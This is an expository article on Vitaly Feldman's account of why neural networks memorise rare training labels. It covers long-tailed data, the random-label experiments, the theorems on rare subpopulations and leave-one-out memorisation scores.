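# Tail and typical examples in Feldman's account of memorisation and generalisation in neural networks

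## Why fitting every training label was a puzzle

Classification is the task of assigning an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories. In machine learning, a program learns to do this from labelled examples. The best image classifiers of the 2010s were neural networks. Oddly, they did well on new pictures even though ordinary training made them fit nearly every training example, including those with wrong labels or unrecognisable pictures. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman explained this by arguing that a learning algorithm has to store the labels of rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, which goes against a good deal of older statistical advice.

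### Training, testing and the gap

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each labelled with one of ten classes, such as aeroplane, frog or ship. Researchers give 50,000 of the photographs, with their labels, to a learning algorithm, which returns a classifier, and they keep the other 10,000 for testing. Training accuracy is the share of the 50,000 that the classifier labels correctly, and test accuracy is the share of the 10,000. Theorists assume that both sets come independently from the same source, so test accuracy estimates how well the classifier will do on new pictures of the same kind. The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test accuracy.

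A neural network computes its answer from the pixels using many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, by a procedure called stochastic gradient descent, to reduce errors on the training examples. The networks discussed here have far more weights than training examples, so they can easily match any set of labels.

Some of those labels will be wrong (label noise), and careful checking does not remove all of the errors. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, vetted it by hand, but *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) cites error rates of up to 4% in some of ImageNet's fine-grained categories.

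Classical theory has clear advice about such labels. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, gives the typical form of its guarantee, which holds with high probability for every classifier in a chosen family:

error on new data < training error + a term that grows like √(capacity / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and capacity measures how flexibly the family can match arbitrary labels. Suppose one of 50,000 training photographs shows a dog but is labelled "cat". Fitting that label lowers the training error by 0.00002, but it requires a more flexible family, which raises the capacity term, and it adds no true information about cats. It is therefore better not to fit this label. A classifier that fits such accidents of the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data is overfitting, and methods for preventing this are called regularisation. Weight decay penalises large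 weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, data augmentation adds cropped or recoloured copies of the images, and early stopping ends training before the fit is complete. Belkin quotes a popular textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

### The random-label experiment

Practice had moved far from this advice. Feldman writes that deep networks usually reach 95 to 100% training accuracy, even on datasets where test accuracy is often only 50 to 80%. To reach that training accuracy, a network must also fit most of the mislabelled and very unusual images.

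Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained standard image networks with the same settings as before. The random labels had no connection with the pictures, but the networks still fitted them, and training took only a little longer. The results below are for two versions of Inception, a network design from Google, with weight decay, dropout and data augmentation switched off.

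| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

A network trained on random labels classifies test images no better than guessing would. The smaller network had about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 images and could match any labelling. Its capacity is so large that the classical guarantee doesn't rule out any test error, even 100%. Yet the same network, trained with the same settings on the true labels, classified more than 85% of new images correctly.

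Regularisation did not account for the difference. On ImageNet, using all three regularisers raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but the network still fitted 92.18% of its training images. With dropout and weight decay on, it also fitted 91.18% of a million random labels. On CIFAR-10, regularisation raised test accuracy by about three points, and training accuracy stayed at 100%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers help with tuning but are unlikely to be the basic reason that networks generalise.

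They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only some of the images given random labels. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks learned whatever real pattern was left and fitted the random labels by brute force.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why no refinement of the classical guarantee could cover this. Suppose a share q of labels is unpredictable, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a share q of new data. A classifier with zero training error then has a generalisation gap of at least q, however many examples it trains on, so a theorem that promises a small gap cannot apply to it.

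The ImageNet row with true labels matters most for what follows. Training and test images come from the same source, so if a given training image had been left out of training, the network would have labelled it correctly about 60% of the time, as it does with any new image. With the image included, the figure is over 99%. The difference of about 40 points comes from training on that image with its label. Feldman calls this memorisation of the label, and measures it by how much accuracy on an example drops when it is left out of training. Teachers often present memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, and some researchers have equated it with the gap between training and test accuracy. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in their survey *SoK*, object that the gap is an average, so it cannot show which examples a model has memorised.

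### Two earlier answers

The phenomenon is older than deep learning. Random forests and AdaBoost, two methods that combine many simple classifiers, often reach their best test accuracy while fitting the training data perfectly. Belkin recalls that the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit. After Zhang and colleagues published their paper, theorists worked mostly on two kinds of answer.

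One explanation is implicit regularisation, the idea that the training procedure itself favours simple solutions. For example, when a linear model has more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, but gradient descent that starts from zero always arrives at the one with the smallest norm (the shortest vector of weights). It is doubtful how much this explains. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. After they passed the images through a standard filter, the error halved but the norm rose to 390, when it should have fallen if a small norm is what makes a model good. Ten years later, Sterkenburg and colleagues still find no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual fitted model to its accuracy on new data.

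Feldman raises a different objection, which would hold even if someone proved such a theorem. Implicit regularisation could explain why training picks a good model from among those that fit perfectly, but not why training should fit perfectly at all when test error is large and many of the labels look worthless.

The other answer concerns interpolation, which here means an exact fit to the training data. Several groups proved that interpolation can be harmless. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, did so for models that predict a number as a weighted sum of input features, with random noise in the training targets. They took the smallest-norm exact fit, which absorbs all of the noise into its weights, and asked when it still predicts almost as well as the ideal weights. It does so when the inputs vary strongly along a few directions and very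 slightly along an enormous number of others. The noise then spreads thinly over the weak directions, and since a new input has little extent along any of them, the noise hardly touches the prediction. Up to constant factors, the price of fitting the noise is the noise variance multiplied by

k/n + n/R

where k is the number of strong directions, n the number of training examples and R the effective number of weak directions. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a million equally weak ones, the sum is 0.011, or about 1% of the noise variance. With only 2,000 weak directions the second term alone would be one half, and the overfitting would no longer be benign.

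The result depends a good deal on its setting. Shamir's *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) showed that when the true relationship is not linear, the smallest-norm fit generally tends toward a wrong solution, however much data there is. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that, for some other norms, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

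Feldman accepts these theorems but denies that they solve the puzzle. He points out that, for the same problems, some algorithms that do not fit the data exactly have guarantees that are as good or better. Belkin, who did much to establish the subject, says that good generalisation does not require interpolation and that some regularisation is provably preferable in certain models. The theorems show that exact fitting need not hurt generalisation, but only evidence that it helps would explain why the best classifiers on many benchmarks fit labels that look useless. Some researchers suggested that exact fitting is a by-product of fast training by gradient descent. Feldman replies that exact fitting seems to make little difference to how fast neural networks train, and that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which do not use gradient descent, also fit their data exactly.

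### Long tails

Feldman's own answer starts from how unevenly the data are distributed. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, counted the objects in SUN, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Windows and people appear hundreds of times, while coffins and ziggurats hardly ever appear. Most object types are rare, but together the rare ones make up a significant part of the data, a pattern statisticians call a long-tailed distribution. The imbalance is even greater in nature photographs. Van Horn and colleagues started with an archive in which amateur naturalists had recorded 54,000 kinds of organisms, more than 19,000 of them only once. In *StreetTree* (2026), a worldwide collection of urban tree images, the most common fifth of species account for 97.70% of the images, while 3,333 species have ten or fewer.

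The usual benchmarks are not like this, because their makers balanced the classes. CIFAR-10 has as many frogs as ships, and the largest training class in ImageNet is less than twice the size of the smallest. But within a class, some kinds of image are still much more common than others. Zhu and colleagues found that most people in photographs are standing, and that there are very many other poses, each of them unusual. Similarly, front and side views of buses are common, while articulated buses are rare. Feldman calls each such group a subpopulation, meaning a set of similar inputs that share a label, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A broad label like "bird" covers a great many subpopulations.

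Having few examples of rare groups would matter less if classifiers could apply what they learn from common groups to rare ones. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, tested this with photographs from eBird, a project in which birdwatchers upload their sightings. They trained a network on 1,000 species with 10 images each, and it classified 33.2% of new images correctly. With 100 images of each species, it reached 71.5%. They then kept most species at 10 images and gave a few species many more. Accuracy on the rare species stayed about the same, so the extra pictures of common birds were almost no help with rare ones, at least for the networks of 2017.

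Feldman's answer is that much of the data a classifier will face belongs to subpopulations so rare that the training set contains only one example of each, with a label that cannot be predicted from the other examples. Memorising that label improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation if more of its members turn up later. But the algorithm cannot tell from a single example whether they will, or whether the example is an outlier or mislabelled and will never be useful. To come close to the best possible accuracy, it must therefore fit all of these examples, including the useless ones, because the rare subpopulations together make up too large a share of the data to ignore.

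On Feldman's account, the benefits of fitting unusual examples outweigh the drawbacks, and a large generalisation gap is a consequence. This holds even if training accuracy falls short of 100%, because a network can memorise many labels without fitting them all. Among later work that builds on the idea, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of familiar features.

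### Altered inputs

All of the accuracies so far are clean accuracies, measured on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is measured on images altered in a stated way, and the two main kinds of alteration are adversarial perturbations and common corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier misclassify a particular image. The size of the change is limited. On CIFAR-10, the limit is often that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which a person usually can't see. Common corruptions are ordinary kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog, sensor noise or heavy compression. They are usually easy to see and aren't designed to fool a classifier.

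Adversarial training is the standard defence against the first kind. At each step, it searches for the perturbation of each training image, within the limit, that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed image correctly. This takes several times longer than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unperturbed images. After ordinary training, a network can classify all its training images correctly and still misclassify a copy of one that differs by a few brightness levels.

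## Feldman's model of rare subpopulations

Feldman built a model of classification to calculate how much accuracy a classifier loses for each rare label it fails to fit, which the informal argument does not establish. The model leaves out almost everything about real data except how often each kind of input occurs.

### The set-up

The model has N possible inputs, which Feldman calls points, and no point resembles any other. Each point can represent a whole subpopulation. Every point has a correct label and a frequency, which is the probability that a random input is that point. The training set consists of n independent random inputs with their labels. A classifier's error is the total frequency of the points it gets wrong.

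The learning algorithm starts with a prior over labellings, which gives a probability for every possible way of labelling the N points. The prior may make the label of one point a good guide to the label of another, or it may make every label a coin flip. About the frequencies, the algorithm has at most a list of possible values. Each point independently receives a random value from the list, and dividing by the total of these values makes the frequencies add up to 1. (The division changes the values only slightly if no single value is large, and the calculations here ignore the change.) The algorithm may therefore have the information that a few points are common and thousands are rare, but before training it has no information about which are which.

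Feldman averages the error over random frequencies, labellings and training sets, and compares each algorithm with the best possible algorithm that has the same information. Classical theory usually compares an algorithm with the best classifier in some family, which in this model would make no errors. No algorithm can get close to zero error when much of the data consists of points that never appeared in training, so that comparison would be little help in choosing an algorithm.

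### The expected frequency of a point

Suppose a point x has frequency α and appears ℓ times among the n training examples. Each appearance has probability α, and each of the other n − ℓ examples has probability 1 − α of being a point other than x. Given that an example is not x, the probability of each other point does not depend on α, because the other frequencies are picked independently from the list and scaled to sum to 1 − α. The probability of the whole sequence of training points is therefore α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ) times a factor that is the same for every α.

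Bayes' rule turns this round. Given the training set, the probability that x has frequency α is proportional to its prior probability times α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ), and the common factor cancels. Averaging α with these probabilities gives the expected frequency of x, which Feldman calls τ_ℓ:

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

Here E is an average over the frequencies that a point may have before anyone looks at the data. The result depends only on the list, n and ℓ, so every singleton (a point that appears exactly once in the training set) has the same expected frequency, τ₁.

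### The cost of an unfitted label

Labels and frequencies are independent in the model, so the training labels carry no information about the frequencies. A classifier's expected error is the sum, over all points, of the probability that it mislabels the point times the point's expected frequency.

For a point that appears ℓ times in training, the correct label is in the data. A classifier that reproduces the label loses nothing, and one that predicts another label loses τ_ℓ. For a point that never appears, an algorithm can only predict whichever label the prior and the training labels make most likely. It can do that whatever it predicts on the points in the training set. The best algorithm therefore fits every training label, and any other algorithm pays for what it leaves out. This is Feldman's main theorem:

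expected error ≥ best possible error + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of points seen ℓ times that the classifier gets wrong)

The sum runs over ℓ from 1 to n. The inequality holds for every training set as well as on average. It also holds when the best possible error is large, the case that made exact fitting puzzling. The best algorithm does not need the list of frequencies, since it fits everything anyway, and the list only determines how much a failure to fit increases the error.

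The theorem is about fitting, and an algorithm can fit a label without memorising it if the other examples are enough to predict it. When they are not, the algorithm can fit a singleton only by memorising its label. Feldman says this can happen because the true labelling is too complicated to infer from n examples, or because it follows a simple rule that no practical algorithm can find. So the need to memorise depends on how hard the labels are to predict as well as on the long tail.

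### Useful singletons and outliers

Feldman uses a toy example to show why an algorithm cannot avoid fitting outliers. Each point has one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability. For a training set of size n, half of the data comes from n/2 points with frequency 1/n, and the other half comes from n²/2 points with frequency 1/n². With n = 50,000, there are 25,000 useful points, which each appear about once per training set, and 1.25 billion outliers, which each appear about once in 50,000 training sets.

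A useful point appears exactly once with probability of about 0.37, so the useful points supply about 0.18n singletons. Half of the n training examples are outliers, and the same outlier almost never appears twice, which gives another 0.5n singletons. Altogether about 68% of the training examples are singletons, and 27% of those are useful. The expected frequency of a singleton is then

τ₁ ≈ 0.27 × 1/n + 0.73 × 1/n² ≈ 0.27/n

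Fitting a useful singleton gains 1/n in accuracy, while fitting an outlier gains 1/n², which is 50,000 times less. An algorithm that had the true frequencies could skip every outlier and lose less than 1/n in total. Without them, it can't distinguish useful points from outliers, because each appeared once. Whatever rule it uses to skip some singletons, on average 27% of those it skips will be useful. If it gets half of the training set wrong, it loses about 0.5 × 0.27, or 13 percentage points of accuracy. This is on top of a best possible error of about 34%, which arises because 68% of the data never appeared in training and even the best algorithm has to guess on those points. To avoid the additional loss, it has to store the labels of nearly three outliers for every useful point.

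Standard generalisation theory would lead to the opposite conclusion. Feldman considers two common ways of bounding the generalisation gap from the training data, one based on how well the algorithm could fit random labels and the other on how much its predictions change when one example is left out. Someone who used either bound to decide how many labels to store would store no singletons. A bound that doesn't use the frequency list has to hold even if every singleton is an outlier, and in that case storing them gains nothing.

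### Zipf's law and other distributions

Zipf's law usually approximates real frequencies better than a two-tier split does. Under this law, the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, as words in a text roughly do. Feldman works out the case of 50,000 points and 50,000 training examples. The most common point makes up nearly 9% of the data, and the rarest has an expected count of only 0.09 in the training set. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n.

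Suppose there are ten equally likely labels, and the other examples don't help predict a singleton's label. An algorithm that does not store these labels gets nine in ten of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the best possible error of about 15%, for a total of about 22%. With two labels, it adds about 4 points to a best possible error of 8.5%.

The simplest case has n equally common points, so all of the singletons are useful. It comes from *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020), which extends Feldman's work. The table compares it with the other cases. The last column gives the loss for an algorithm that gets every singleton wrong, so random guessing would have a somewhat lower loss.

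| Frequencies | Singletons, as a share of training examples | τ₁ × n | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| n equally common points | 37% | 1 | 37 points |
| half the data at 1/n, half at 1/n² | 68% | 0.27 | 18 points |
| Zipf's law, N = n = 50,000 | 17% | 0.47 | 8 points |
| no frequencies near 1/n (n = 50,000) | 50% | under 0.00003 | about 0.001 points |

The last row shows a case where the effect disappears. Feldman proves that τ₁ is negligible if there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/n. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, half of the data comes from points with a frequency of 2 in 10 billion, and every other point has an expected count of more than 25. Half of the training examples are then singletons, but nearly all of them are outliers, and ignoring them barely increases the generalisation error. Feldman also shows that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of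 the data whose frequency lies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. This bound is cautious, since it guarantees only 0.1/n in the toy case, where the true value is 0.27/n.

A dataset can therefore be full of rare examples that are not worth memorising. The benefit of memorisation depends on how much of the data belongs to subpopulations that are rare enough to appear only once in the training set but common enough to turn up again. That share changes with the size of the training set. A subpopulation that supplies one image in 50,000 will supply about a hundred in five million, which may be enough to make its label easy to predict.

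*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers some evidence from a real network. It reports a test on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with far fewer training images for some classes and an unchanged test set. The test compared a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a series of patches, trained with and without a penalty that stops memorisation. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes helped and sometimes did not. The failure on small classes fits Feldman's account, although 80 images is far more than the single example per subpopulation that his argument centres on. A class of that size may consist of many small subpopulations, or the penalty may suppress more than the storing of individual labels, and the test cannot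 distinguish between these explanations.

### Wrong labels

So far every label has been correct, and fitting an outlier has neither helped nor hurt. Feldman's next theorem allows for wrong labels. It uses a confidence margin for each singleton, which is the probability that its label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative, given all the training data. If the difference is negative, the margin is zero. (Feldman's formula has "min" where it needs "max". With "min" the margin could never be positive and the bound would be trivial.) Not fitting a singleton then adds at least τ₁ times the margin to the expected error.

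For example, suppose each label has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and the labels are otherwise unpredictable. The margin is 0.8. In the Zipf case with ten labels, not storing the singletons' labels then adds just under 6 points to the error, instead of about 7. Some of the stored labels will be wrong, but the algorithm cannot identify them, and the given label is still the best guess for any one singleton.

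This reasoning does not extend to an example from a common subpopulation. If one of a hundred similar photographs of frogs has the label "ship", a learner can tell from the other 99 that the label is wrong, and memorising it can make predictions worse. When some labels are wrong, fitting the training data perfectly may therefore not be the best strategy, even though memorising singletons still is. Feldman adds that in most benchmarks label errors are few and mainly affect unusual examples. That would explain why algorithms tuned on these benchmarks memorise so readily.

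### From points to photographs

In Feldman's model, a test input can be identical to a training input, but photographs almost never repeat pixel for pixel. Changing any trained classifier's answers from right to wrong on only the exact training images would leave its accuracy on new images practically unchanged. Fitting the training data can therefore affect accuracy on new images only if the answer on one image affects the answers on similar images.

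Feldman therefore replaces each point with a subpopulation of many inputs that share a label, and adds an assumption called subpopulation coupling. For a subpopulation with ℓ examples in the training set, the assumption compares the algorithm's prediction on one of those examples with its prediction on a random new member of the subpopulation. Training involves chance, so each prediction has a probability distribution. The coupling has strength λ_ℓ if no event differs in probability between the two distributions by more than 1 − λ_ℓ. At strength 1 the distributions are identical, and at strength 0 they can differ in any way. The main theorem still holds with each τ_ℓ multiplied by λ_ℓ. In the Zipf case with ten labels, a strength of 0.5 would reduce the guaranteed loss from 7 points to about 3.5.

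The strength of the coupling depends on both the algorithm and the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If every member of a subpopulation is closer to all the other members than to anything outside, one training example labels the whole subpopulation, so the strength is 1.

Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, provided that different subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In Feldman's example of randomly scattered subpopulations, on the order of n² dimensions are enough for n training examples. For 50,000 examples that is billions of dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The condition may be far stronger than necessary, but the theorem does not cover image classifiers of realistic size.

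Feldman expects neural networks to show coupling too, but only by analogy, since their last layer is a linear classifier and they behave in some ways like nearest-neighbour methods. Whether a particular network shows coupling has to be measured.

### How far the premises hold

The argument depends most on the premise that an algorithm cannot tell a useful singleton from an outlier. In the basic model this is true by construction, because points have no features and their frequencies are independent. Real images, however, have features that can provide clues. A blank or garbled picture looks like an outlier, and a large collection of unlabelled photographs would show which kinds of image are common. With such clues, some singletons would have an expected frequency above τ₁ and others below it, and an algorithm could skip memorising the least promising ones with little loss of accuracy. The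 argument applies fully only to singletons without such clues.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*. They object that existing theory does not distinguish valid but unusual examples from noise and outliers, although memorising the former helps and memorising the latter creates risks for privacy and robustness. Feldman would presumably reply that a single example often does not contain enough information to make the distinction. The objection is strongest when information from another source makes the distinction possible.

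Feldman also assumes that subpopulations never overlap and that each has a single label. This leaves out ambiguous inputs, such as a photograph so blurred that it could equally show a cat or a dog. If the overlap is small, the theorem still holds with a correspondingly small correction. For larger overlaps, Feldman argues without a full proof that seeing one example of a subpopulation still raises its expected frequency, which can be enough to make its label worth storing.

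The subpopulations in a real dataset are also hard to identify. Feldman notes that they depend on the features the learning algorithm uses, so they need not match categories that people would recognise. Two kinds of image may be separate subpopulations for one network and a single subpopulation for another. The frequency list therefore cannot be counted from the data alone, and the figures from Zipf's law illustrate the size of the effect but do not estimate it for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

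The theorem gives a lower bound on the extra error that results from not fitting training examples. It does not guarantee that a network that fits them all will come close to the best possible accuracy.

### A model with a guarantee

Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, try to provide such a guarantee in a small example. The inputs form three round clusters with centres on a straight line. The middle cluster is the positive class. The outer two form the negative class, with a share p of its examples in a large cluster on one side and the rest in a small cluster on the other. They compare a linear classifier, which draws one straight boundary, with a mixture classifier that can fit a separate cluster to the rare negatives.

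No straight boundary can put both negative clusters on the same side, so the linear classifier always gets most of the small cluster wrong. Its error cannot fall below about (1 − p)/2, the small cluster's share of all the data. The error of the mixture classifier approaches zero as the clusters move apart and the training set grows. The gap between the two is at least

(1 − p)/2 − exp(−‖μ‖²/2σ²)

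up to an error from estimating the centres, which shrinks as the training set grows. Here ‖μ‖ is half the distance between neighbouring centres and σ is the spread of each cluster. With p = 0.9 the first term is 5 points. If ‖μ‖ is four times σ, the second term is negligible and the guarantee is almost the full 5 points. If it is only twice σ, the second term is 13.5 points and the formula guarantees nothing.

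The example shows that a model must be flexible enough to represent rare groups, but not that it must memorise single examples. In Bolatov and colleagues' standard simulation, the rare cluster has about 350 of the 7,000 training examples. If it had just one, the gap would be only about 1/n. Feldman's large losses come from adding up the losses from thousands of such clusters, and this model has one. They also assume that p and σ are known in advance, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

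*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) applies a similar approach to differentially private training, which limits and blurs each example's effect, and derives a higher test error for it on long-tailed data.

### Memorising whole inputs

Feldman's theorems are about labels, which contain very little information. Brown and colleagues proved that some tasks require an accurate model to store nearly everything about many of its training inputs, including details irrelevant to the task.

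In one of their tasks, each input is a string of d bits. Each subpopulation has its own label and fixes the bits at a small random set of positions, and all the other bits are random in each example. Suppose d is 10,000 and a subpopulation fixes 400 positions. An algorithm cannot identify these positions from a single training example. But a new member of the subpopulation will agree with that example on about 5,200 bits, while an unrelated string will agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. A model that has kept the whole string can easily detect the difference. A model that has kept only 1,000 of the bits has to distinguish about 520 agreements from 500, give or take 16, which is not reliable when there are many subpopulations to choose from. So the model needs most of the string, although 96% of it is noise.

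To measure this, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who already knows the data distribution completely, and ask how many bits about the particular training set the observer could still learn from the trained model. None of these bits help with the task. When a constant fraction of the examples are singletons, any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy must store on the order of n × d such bits, a constant fraction of the training set. For another task, predicting the next symbol of a string, they prove that the model must hold nearly all the information in a large subset of the examples.

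This statement concerns information and does not show that an attacker could extract the data. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained simple classifiers on synthetic bit-string data and attacked them by searching for inputs that made a chosen label as likely as possible. On average, they recovered over 97% of the bits of the singletons. Their proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language or images, though they expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption.

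### What more data changes

Brown and colleagues count only singletons, so their bound becomes trivial when there are none. With k equally common subpopulations, about k log k training examples are enough to make singletons very unlikely. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, asked how the need to memorise changes when a subpopulation has several examples.

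They studied the task of deciding whether an input comes from a particular cluster or from the background. In the main version the clusters are Gaussian, meaning that each input is a weak signal shared by its cluster plus bell-shaped noise in each of d dimensions. The signal is just strong enough for one example to allow 99% accuracy. Any accurate algorithm that has m examples of the cluster must store on the order of d/m bits of irrelevant detail. For 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 10,000 bits with one example and 1,000 bits with ten. The requirement falls because averaging several examples cancels part of the noise, so the model needs fewer dimensions to detect the signal. A simple algorithm comes close to this limit by averaging the examples and keeping only the first d/m or so coordinates, which works for up to about √d examples.

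How quickly the requirement falls depends on the problem. In the bit-string task, each further example exposes about half of the remaining random positions, because their bits don't match. The requirement falls roughly as d/4ᵐ, so three or four examples remove most of it.

Feldman and colleagues prove that, for data with many clusters, the memorisation requirements of the clusters add up, with each cluster contributing according to its number of examples. This covers the case where the earlier bound failed. With k log k examples and k equally common Gaussian clusters, there are almost no singletons, but a typical cluster has only about log k examples and still requires memorising about d/log k bits. The total is within logarithmic factors of the size of the whole training set, so memorisation can be necessary even when there are almost no singletons.

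*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) discusses these results alongside other work that cautions against overgeneralising the claim that memorisation is necessary. The theorems apply only to algorithms that come close to the best accuracy possible with a given amount of data, and the same problem can require far less memorisation when more data is available. In a version of the cluster task that uses bits instead of Gaussian noise, almost no memorisation is required once a cluster has more than about √d log d examples, because the algorithm can then recover the signal itself and discard the examples.

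## Measuring memorisation by leaving one example out

Feldman's theorems show that an accurate algorithm must memorise many labels, but not which labels a particular network has memorised. Finding those requires comparing networks trained with an example to networks trained without it. Feldman defined memorisation by this comparison, and most later experiments on the long tail use his definition.

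### The definition

Let S be a training set and A a training algorithm. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, A can produce a different classifier h each time. Example i has the input xᵢ and the label yᵢ, and S∖i is the training set without it. The memorisation score of example i is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S∖i]

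The second probability is the example's held-out accuracy.

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of an articulated bus, and 98 of 100 networks trained on the full set label it "bus", but only 6 of 100 networks trained without it do. Its score is 0.98 − 0.06 = 0.92, so the networks get this photograph right almost only because they saw it with its label. If 99 of 100 networks trained on the full set correctly label an ordinary front view of a bus, and 97 of 100 trained without it do too, its score is 0.02, because the other buses are enough to predict its label.

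The score depends on the photograph, the algorithm and the other training examples. Adding a second, very similar photograph of an articulated bus to the training set could bring the first one's score close to zero. A score is negative if training on an example makes the network less likely to label it correctly, but Feldman expects this to be rare with practical algorithms. He informally counts a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed constant such as 0.5, and later experiments have used various thresholds.

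The influence of training example i on test example j is the probability that a network classifies j correctly after training on S, minus the same probability after training on S∖i. If 70 of 100 networks trained with the articulated bus recognise another articulated bus in the test set, and 40 of 100 trained without it do, the influence is 0.30. The memorisation score is the influence of a training example on itself. Feldman's argument uses both quantities, because memorising a label helps only if it also improves predictions on new members of the subpopulation.

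### What the average score equals

Averaged over all the training examples, the first probability in the definition is the training accuracy. In the second, example i is new to the network, which trained only on the other n − 1 examples. All the examples come independently from the same source, so over random training sets this probability averages to the accuracy on new data after training on n − 1 examples. The difference between the two accuracies is also the difference between the two errors:

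expected average score = expected test error − expected training error

The average score is thus the generalisation gap, except that the test error belongs to a training set with one example fewer, which makes a negligible difference in practice. (Feldman's printed lemma has the two errors the wrong way round. As printed, it would give a negative average score to any network that fits its training data better than new data.)

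Average scores can therefore be estimated from ordinary accuracy figures. For Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' ImageNet network, the gap of about 40 points between training and test accuracy means an average score of about 0.40. No score can exceed 1, so at least a third of the training images must have had scores above 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the average was about 0.14 with the true labels and about 0.90 with random ones. The average for random labels is below 1 because a network trained without the example still has a one-in-ten chance of guessing its label.

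Rearranging the definition for a single example gives a second identity:

error on example i after training with it = error on example i after training without it − mem(A, S, i)

This formalises the earlier claim that an algorithm can fit an unpredictable label only by memorising it. If ten labels are equally likely and the other data give no clue, a network trained without the example gets it wrong 90% of the time. For the algorithm to get it right 98% of the time after training on it, the example's memorisation score must be 0.88. An algorithm whose scores could never exceed 0.3 would get such examples right at most 40% of the time, even after training on them. By Feldman's theorem, failing to fit these singletons reduces accuracy on new data.

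### Estimating every score at once

Measuring the scores directly would take an enormous amount of computing. The standard deviation of a proportion estimated from k training runs is at most 0.5/√k, so reducing it to 0.1 takes up to 25 runs. Networks trained on the full set can be reused for every example, but each example also needs its own set of networks trained without it. With 50,000 examples this comes to 1.25 million runs, and halving the standard deviation would quadruple that number. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports that training one ResNet50, a common image network, took about four hours on a graphics processor. At that speed, 1.25 million runs would take one processor about 570 years.

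Feldman and Zhang's estimator leaves out many examples at a time:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing 70% of the examples.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each example, separate the networks whose subset contained it from those whose subset did not.
4. Subtract the share of correct answers in the second group from the share in the first.

Feldman and Zhang used t = 4,000 subsets for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, and t = 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 subsets, each example is in about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. If 2,744 of the 2,800 networks trained on the articulated bus classify it correctly, and 72 of the other 1,200 do, its estimated score is again 0.92. Reusing the networks saves computation, since each CIFAR-100 network serves as a "without" network for 15,000 examples. The same networks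 can also be used to estimate the influence of every training example on every test example.

The estimator targets the average leave-one-out score over random training sets 70% as large as the real one, which differs slightly from the original score. The difference matters most for an image with one close relative, such as a near-duplicate. The image's original score is about zero, because a network trained without it can still learn the label from the duplicate. But in the estimator, 30% of the networks trained without the image were also trained without its duplicate, so the estimate is near 0.3. With two duplicates, it would be about 0.09.

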